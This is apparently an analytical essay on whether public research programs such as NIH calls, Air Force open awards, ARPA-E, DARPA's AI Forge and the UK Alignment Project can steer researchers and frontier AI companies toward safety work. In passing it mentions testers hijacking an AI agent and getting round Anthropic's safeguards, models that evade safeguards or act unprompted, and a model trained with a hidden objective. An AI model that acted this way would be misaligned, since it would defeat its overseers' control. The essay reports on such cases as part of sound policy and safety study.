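Myers used a quirk in the NIH's budget to find out whether winners changed their work. Reviewers judge an application alongside others in the same branch of science, but it competes for money with applications to the same institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has less to spend. Comparing such applicants separates the effect of the grant from the quality of the scientist.

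Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The awards in the appendix averaged about $400,000 in the first year and $1.9 million in all. At the first-year rate, a typical award would have lasted nearly five years. By this rough calculation, the scientists kept to the new direction for about as long as the NIH funded them.

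This is discouraging for AI Forge, whose projects last twelve months. It doesn't rule out a lasting effect from directed funding, because Myers followed only the winners, not the people who might have built on their papers. DARPA's speech programs lasted partly because they offered shared data and regular tests, which an isolated grant does not, and these attracted researchers the agency had never paid.

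Targeted grants do not seem to have produced worse science. In the model with the most controls, winning either a targeted or an ordinary grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 percent. Applicants for targeted grants, whether or not they won, later published an average of 10.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 9.0 for other applicants, although their earlier records were almost the same. The draft had found the costs and benefits of the two kinds of funding about equal. The published version favors targeted funding more, suggesting that the more productive scientists it attracts may more than make up for its extra cost.

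Funders pay the extra cost through larger awards. When the same scientist won both kinds of grant, the targeted one was about 22 percent larger in its first year. If scientists lost nothing by changing topics, they would keep entering the better-funded competitions until the advantage disappeared.

### Narrow topics and open calls at the Air Force

Myers compared topics chosen by officials with topics chosen by scientists. The U.S. Air Force has run a similar comparison in a program that pays small companies to do research. Its officials traditionally wrote very narrow topics, such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added open calls, which let companies propose any technology they thought it might need.

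*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff had nearly the same scores, so a large difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the award. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, gives much stronger evidence than comparing all winners with all losers, because the best firms might have succeeded without the award.

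| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| An unusually original patent | +7 points | No effect |
| More awards from the same kind of program | No effect | Increase, weakly significant |

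The open awards did better even though they were worth only about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for the other kind. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference held up in many alternative versions of the analysis.

Firms that applied to open calls were also more often in places like Silicon Valley and more likely to have venture capital already. These differences could have explained the result, so Howell and colleagues looked separately at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of an unusually original patent by about 11. Winners in the less specific conventional topics also did better on patents than winners in the narrowest ones. The openness of the call therefore seems to matter in itself.

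It is less clear what the awards changed. Howell and colleagues counted any later military contract, even one for a different technology. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, received a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is too short to develop a rocket, so the award probably did more to introduce Aevum to a customer than to change its research.

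That may also explain why $50,000 had such a large effect when Myers found that millions were needed. The Air Force encouraged firms to find military uses for something they were already developing for private customers, so it did not have to pay them to change direction. The study is good evidence that open calls improve commercial success and military adoption, but it doesn't show that they steer research.

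Specifying too much is a risk, because officials who ask for a particular device can get only what they already know to ask for. DARPA's calls usually fall between the Air Force's open calls and its requests for specific devices, since the manager chooses the problem and leaves the method to the applicants. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open calls suit modular technologies with low barriers to entry and a strong civilian industry. Much AI software fits this description, but training a frontier model does not. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, but the evidence from scores and cutoffs leaves less room for a favorable reading than interviews would.

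### Managers' choices at ARPA-E

Neither study examined managers with DARPA's freedom to choose what to fund. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the U.S. government modeled on DARPA, gives its program managers this freedom but also asks outside experts to score every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore compare what managers funded with what they would have funded by score alone. They analyzed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which managers chose 31 percent.

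One program on batteries for electric cars received 74 proposals and funded nine. A strict ranking would have selected the nine with the highest average scores from expert reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney call a project "promoted" if a manager funded it from below that cutoff. Of 165 completed projects across the agency, 55 percent were promoted. The figure would have been closer to 69 percent if managers had ignored the scores, so they paid some attention to the experts but often overruled them.

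Managers tended to back proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose two proposals in the same program average 3 points out of 5, one with scores of 3, 3 and 3 and the other with 2, 3 and 4. In Goldstein and Kearney's main model, the second was about 14 percentage points more likely to win. This result weakened when the researchers excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, but managers' preference for proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly grew stronger. A low score from another reviewer did not deter them. They also favored proposals that reviewers described as "creative" over others with the same average score.

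The promoted projects performed about as well as the rest in their first few years. They were 6 percentage points less likely to have produced a paper and 3 points more likely to have led to a patent application, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error for patent applications was about 23 points in either direction, so a large difference could easily have gone undetected. Projects that managers had chosen despite one very low score were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application.

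Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have turned out, so Goldstein and Kearney can't say whether the managers chose better than the reviewers would have. They can say only that taking more risks didn't obviously hurt early results. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

An earlier study, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that ARPA-E's managers often changed a project's schedule or budget after choosing it, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that they shortened or cut produced less in the short term. This is consistent with managers correctly identifying the weak projects, but cutting a project's budget would reduce its output anyway.

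The evidence on commercial success is mixed. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that start-ups patented at twice the rate after winning an ARPA-E award, even after accounting for other influences on patenting. But patenting doesn't measure sales, and the article also discusses the difficulty of financing the step from development to full-scale demonstration. About a third of the completed projects in Goldstein and Kearney's data had attracted private money, formed a company or shown some other sign of market interest.

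These studies support the claim that managers fund different projects from those a panel would choose. They provide little evidence on whether managers can change researchers' direction, because every applicant was answering a call that a manager had already written. For a safety program, the managers' most useful habit may be favoring proposals that divide reviewers. In a field as divided as interpretability, ranking proposals strictly by average score would tend to penalize any approach that one camp disliked.

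### Biomedical scientists, small firms and AI researchers

A biomedical laboratory may own instruments that cost more than $100,000 each and are useless for a different kind of research. AI researchers mostly use general-purpose chips and software, so they can change topics without replacing their equipment. They also have recent practice at switching, since people from many other specialties moved into language models. It therefore probably takes less money to persuade an AI researcher to change topics than to persuade a virologist.

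Other obstacles to changing topics are much the same in both fields. A professor who has spent ten years on computer vision knows its literature, has a reputation in it and has students halfway through dissertations on it. Myers's result suggests that formal verification researchers would move to AI sandboxes fairly easily and that computer vision researchers would need more persuading. Doctoral students have less to give up, so fellowships might buy more change per dollar than grants to established laboratories. However, only about 20 percent of applicants to the NIH's calls were new investigators, compared with 26 percent for ordinary grants.

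AI researchers also have better alternatives to government funding than biomedical researchers do. The NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and few companies will pay a virologist to continue the same academic work. An AI researcher who dislikes a government program may be able to join a company for a higher salary and far more computing power. This would make steering more expensive, at least for the researchers companies most want to hire. Access to frontier models might then persuade academics at a lower cost than cash, but none of the studies tested such an offer.

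The Air Force's applicants are a poor guide to frontier companies. Half had no more than about five employees, and a first military contract could greatly improve their prospects. They are more like start-ups that sell verification or security tools, for which a government customer might matter just as much.

AI research also changes more in four or five years than virology does. Most of GARD's measurements, for example, were no longer relevant when the program ended. A group that spends four years on interpretability and then leaves may still have contributed when it mattered. But a group that AI Forge pays for twelve months may have only begun to learn the subject when its funding ends.

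DARPA could find out more by having its council score every AI Forge abstract, keeping the scores, and tracking what both the winning and losing teams publish. This would cost little, but the results would take years to become informative because AI Forge can collect at most 129 abstracts in a cycle, one from each participating institution. Myers's comparison of grants included nearly 5,000 applications to targeted calls.

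## Whether public programs can move companies that outspend them

DARPA and ARIA can pay a university group to take up a new subject because the group needs the money. Frontier AI companies do not need it, and they already employ many of the people a program manager would most like to redirect. If public programs influence these companies at all, they probably do so by supplying something the companies lack or by changing what customers demand.

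### The gap in money, computing and people

OpenAI's accounts give the clearest public figure for a frontier company's research spending. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion the year before, according to audited documents that Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified.

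That is about $53 million a day. The table shows how long OpenAI would have taken, at that rate, to spend as much as several public programs, including the Alignment Project, a British research fund discussed below. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Public money | Amount | Time at OpenAI's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| One AI Forge project, at the first cycle's cap | $1.5 million | 41 minutes |
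| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 16 hours |
| HACMS | $60 million | 27 hours |
| Explainable AI, before its final year | $73 million | 33 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 36 hours |
| All of DARPA in 2021 | $3.5 billion | 67 days |

Most of OpenAI's research money presumably goes into making models more capable, so a company's safety spending would be a fairer comparison. Anthropic has published a rough measure of its own. During one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing the company devoted to AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, as You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculated for the research group Epoch AI. Some of that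 served customers. If half went to research, the safety share for the quarter would be

$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $300 million.

The one-half share is an assumption, and one week may not be typical. But even if only a quarter went to research, Anthropic's spending on computing for safety over three months would be nearly twice Safeguarded AI's entire budget. This spending estimate also leaves out salaries. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing doesn't measure the whole effort.

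The gap in staff costs is also large. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each Anthropic employee costs the company more than $100,000 per month. One AI Forge award would pay for one such employee for about fifteen months. The same award would support several doctoral students for a year, so public programs are less far behind in the number of people they can support than in money.

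Companies also control who sees inside their models. A June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies some early access to models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers are asked to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before its first outside release. The order doesn't help university teams that want to study a model's internal activity. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised independent evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but the evaluators' job is to check the company's practices.

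### Why capital spending is a poor match

The capital spending of large technology companies, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, is often used to compare public and private AI funding, but it greatly overstates what frontier companies spend on research. Capital spending pays for buildings and machines that last for years, and many of those machines run other businesses' software. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, by an estimate from Epoch AI, and all the leading developers together were probably using less than half.

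It also attributes spending to the wrong companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some frontier developers mostly rent their computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron thinks was mostly the cost of training models. Microsoft bought the machines with its capital spending and OpenAI paid to use them from its research budget, so adding the two amounts would count the same computers twice.

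Long-term commitments are no better a measure. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is more than 50 times its third-quarter operating expenses, and the company will need much of the capacity to serve customers. Research and development spending is the best basis for comparison, although companies decide what to include in it.

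### Industry's share of models and safety research

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index found that industry produced almost 90 percent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. Epoch AI tracked the computing of five frontier developers in September 2026, and all five are companies or parts of companies.

Industry's share of safety research is much harder to establish, and there doesn't seem to be a current count. Published papers are a poor guide because companies keep some of their work private. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. Many university groups also work on safety, so industry's share of the papers is probably much smaller than its share of the models. But experiments that need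 access to a frontier model's internals happen mainly inside the companies.

### Neglected work and the Alignment Project

A small program can pay for research that companies don't pursue. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is the largest recent attempt of this kind outside DARPA and ARIA. It funds work on two problems set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it tries to, and how to build systems that don't try.

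The UK AI Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million. OpenAI later added about £5.6 million and Microsoft gave more, which brought the total to over £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing from Amazon and Anthropic. The news site DIGIT put the cloud credits at up to £5 million, an amount Anthropic spends on computing in about an hour and a half.

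More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, and the winning projects included work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. These subjects are not closely related to what a company needs for its next product. The average grant was about £450,000 and the chance of winning about 7.5 percent, so the expected award per applicant was only about £34,000. If Myers's findings about biomedical scientists carry over, that amount would attract mostly people whose work was already close to the subject, though the grants could still let them do more of it.

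The project gives managers less authority than DARPA's programs do. AISI sets the problems, but researchers propose their own projects, and no single manager designs how the pieces fit together or moves money between teams every few months. AISI's staff have the advantage of testing frontier models themselves, so they see how the newest systems fail.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic among the project's backers and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter among its advisers. The companies' involvement could help results reach them, but it could also discourage projects they would find awkward. There is no public evidence yet that a grant has changed what any company does. OpenAI's contribution equals about three and a half hours of its 2025 research spending, so it is at best a weak sign of interest.

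### Tests, free tools and trained people

Government testers have produced the best evidence that public programs can affect companies. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of AI Forge's partners, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. That September, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response instead of blocking only that attack.

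In both cases the companies described what they changed and why, so there is little doubt about the cause. The testers had access to unreleased systems or internal details and the skill to use it. But fixing a flaw is a much smaller change than adopting a new research direction, and the companies already had a commercial reason to fix these flaws.

Companies can adopt free tools they never asked for. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, open-source software for testing AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic used it as the basis for Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behavior. Anthropic could easily have written its own version, so Inspect probably saved some engineering time and made results easier for outsiders to repeat. No one has shown that the tools from DARPA's GARD program had even that much effect.

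Companies also hire people trained with public money. Researchers from academic verification worked on both of the large proof projects that Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced in 2026. Their skills had taken years to acquire, but the companies had already decided to use them. A better test of influence would be whether new employees persuaded a company to start something it had not planned, which is rarely clear from company announcements. At current salaries, a program is unlikely to keep its best graduates in universities, so it may make sense to count their departure as a form of transition.

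### Purchasing rules and standards

The Pentagon can demand things of its suppliers that a research manager cannot. In October 2026 two senators introduced a bill, not yet law, that would apply to companies with defense AI contracts worth $100 million or more. As Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it, these companies would have to:

- report serious security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours;
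- report significant vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of recognizing them as such;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted;
- certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

A company can report only the behavior it detects, so a rule like this would be much more useful with good monitoring tools. The rule would also give the makers of those tools a market, which interpretability and verification often lack. A DARPA program could supply the tests, and the purchasing rule would give companies a reason to use them.

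The money gives the Pentagon little leverage, though. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies. One of them, Anthropic, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200 million every 26 hours. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic began a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use of its models, and in May the Pentagon left Anthropic out of a new set of agreements. The dispute was still unresolved in October. Anthropic evidently preferred losing the business to giving up its limits, and another company might give up a contract to avoid a safety rule.

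Other firms do seem to care about government business. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The safety measures under discussion were secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they went beyond what the companies had already planned.

Standards could reach companies that don't sell to the military if people trust whoever applies them. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners"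 that get early access to models. AI Forge bars these research centers from its projects, so one group would develop the tests and another would apply them. That separation might be useful, but someone would have to make sure the assessors adopted the research.

### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the best-known private funder of AI safety research. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, slightly more than the Alignment Project's first round. Applicants could begin with a 300-word statement.

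The organization can fund individuals, new institutes and researchers in almost any country, and its staff don't need to justify projects on defense grounds. It has also supported MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS graduates have gone on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the organization cannot write purchasing rules or give researchers classified information, and it depends heavily on one couple's interests, whereas a public agency depends on a legislature's.

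Open Philanthropy once tried to influence a frontier company directly. In 2017 it granted OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board. The sum mattered to OpenAI then, but at its 2025 rate of research spending, OpenAI would spend that much in about fourteen hours. A foundation of this size could not easily repeat the arrangement with a leading company today.

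Much larger donations may be coming from AI companies' staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in charges for a program that matches its employees' donations. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would nearly equal the combined budgets of HACMS, Safeguarded AI and the first years of Explainable AI. These donors know the technology well, but many own shares in Anthropic, so public money may become more valuable for research that could hurt the company.

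### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Companies have already done some of the work that public managers planned to pay for. ARIA canceled its machine-learning work because it expected companies to do it, and the proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026 largely confirmed that expectation. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five company goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". If companies are going to fully fund work on a problem, a public grant only pays for a slower version of that work or draws scarce researchers away from something else.

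It is hard to predict which problems companies will neglect. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to have little incentive to study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave. Within months, Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find the objective. A manager who chose that subject because they expected companies to neglect it would have been wrong before a normal program was halfway through.

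Companies' incentives are more predictable than their research plans. A company has little reason to build a test that makes its own model look worse than a competitor's, or to publish evidence that nobody should deploy a profitable product. It may also stop funding safety work when money gets tight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic's leaders would do, but a public program would be unwise to rely on their goodwill.

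Public money might also let companies spend less of their own. This seems unlikely for university grants, since $1.5 million is too small to affect a budget of billions. It is a bigger concern when the government tests products for security flaws, because companies could come to treat the testing as a free service.

### Whether safety tools speed up capabilities

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments of their behavior, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used this approach to train ChatGPT to follow instructions, which helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Interpretability research could likewise help engineers fix a model's weaknesses, and AI models already learn from exercises checked by proof checkers.

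A model of AI progress shows how large the effect might be. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose a free debugging tool makes a company's researchers 10 percent more productive. Progress would be about 5 percent faster, since 1.1^0.55 is about 1.054. If the same company moved a tenth of its research computing from capabilities to safety, progress would be about 5 percent slower, since 0.9^0.45 is about 0.954. A public program could therefore cancel out a fairly large concession from a company by giving it one very useful tool. The 10 percent productivity gain is hypothetical, and few university projects would have an effect close to that size.

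A few million dollars of public money can expand safety research by a much larger percentage than AI research overall, because safety is a much smaller field. If safety research uses 6 percent of research computing, an extra dollar of computing for safety increases the safety total by about 17 times the percentage by which it increases the overall total. Defenders of public programs often argue instead that a few million dollars can't noticeably speed up an industry that spends billions. That argument is weaker because a program that small might not affect safety either.

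Managers can also choose research topics that improve safety more than capabilities. A verified sandbox or a method for detecting hidden triggers does little to make a model smarter, though either may make customers more willing to buy the model. Reliability is harder to separate from capability, since an agent that rarely fails is both safer and more useful. DARPA may not see this overlap as a drawback, because AI Forge is also meant to advance American AI.

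### Whether multi-year programs are too slow

DARPA programs have usually lasted about four years. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold each year. At that pace, it would grow 256-fold during such a program and double every six months, which is how often AI Forge plans to revise its challenges. This growth can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could use a much larger share of the world's AI computing within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

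AI is also changing how the companies do research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the company's additional computing. On either estimate, a university team that spends its first six months hiring students will have trouble keeping up.

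Shorter projects help with this, but they leave researchers little time to learn a subject. Managers can instead fund work that doesn't depend on one generation of models. A precise specification for a sandbox applies to any model inside it, and a trained tester can test the next system too. University researchers can use AI to work faster, although they will have less computing power than the companies and may depend on them for access.

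Researchers disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If extra computing explains much of it, as Tadepalli argues, governments could slow progress by restricting the computing that companies use for research, which would give public programs more time to produce results. But no program manager has the authority to impose such a limit.
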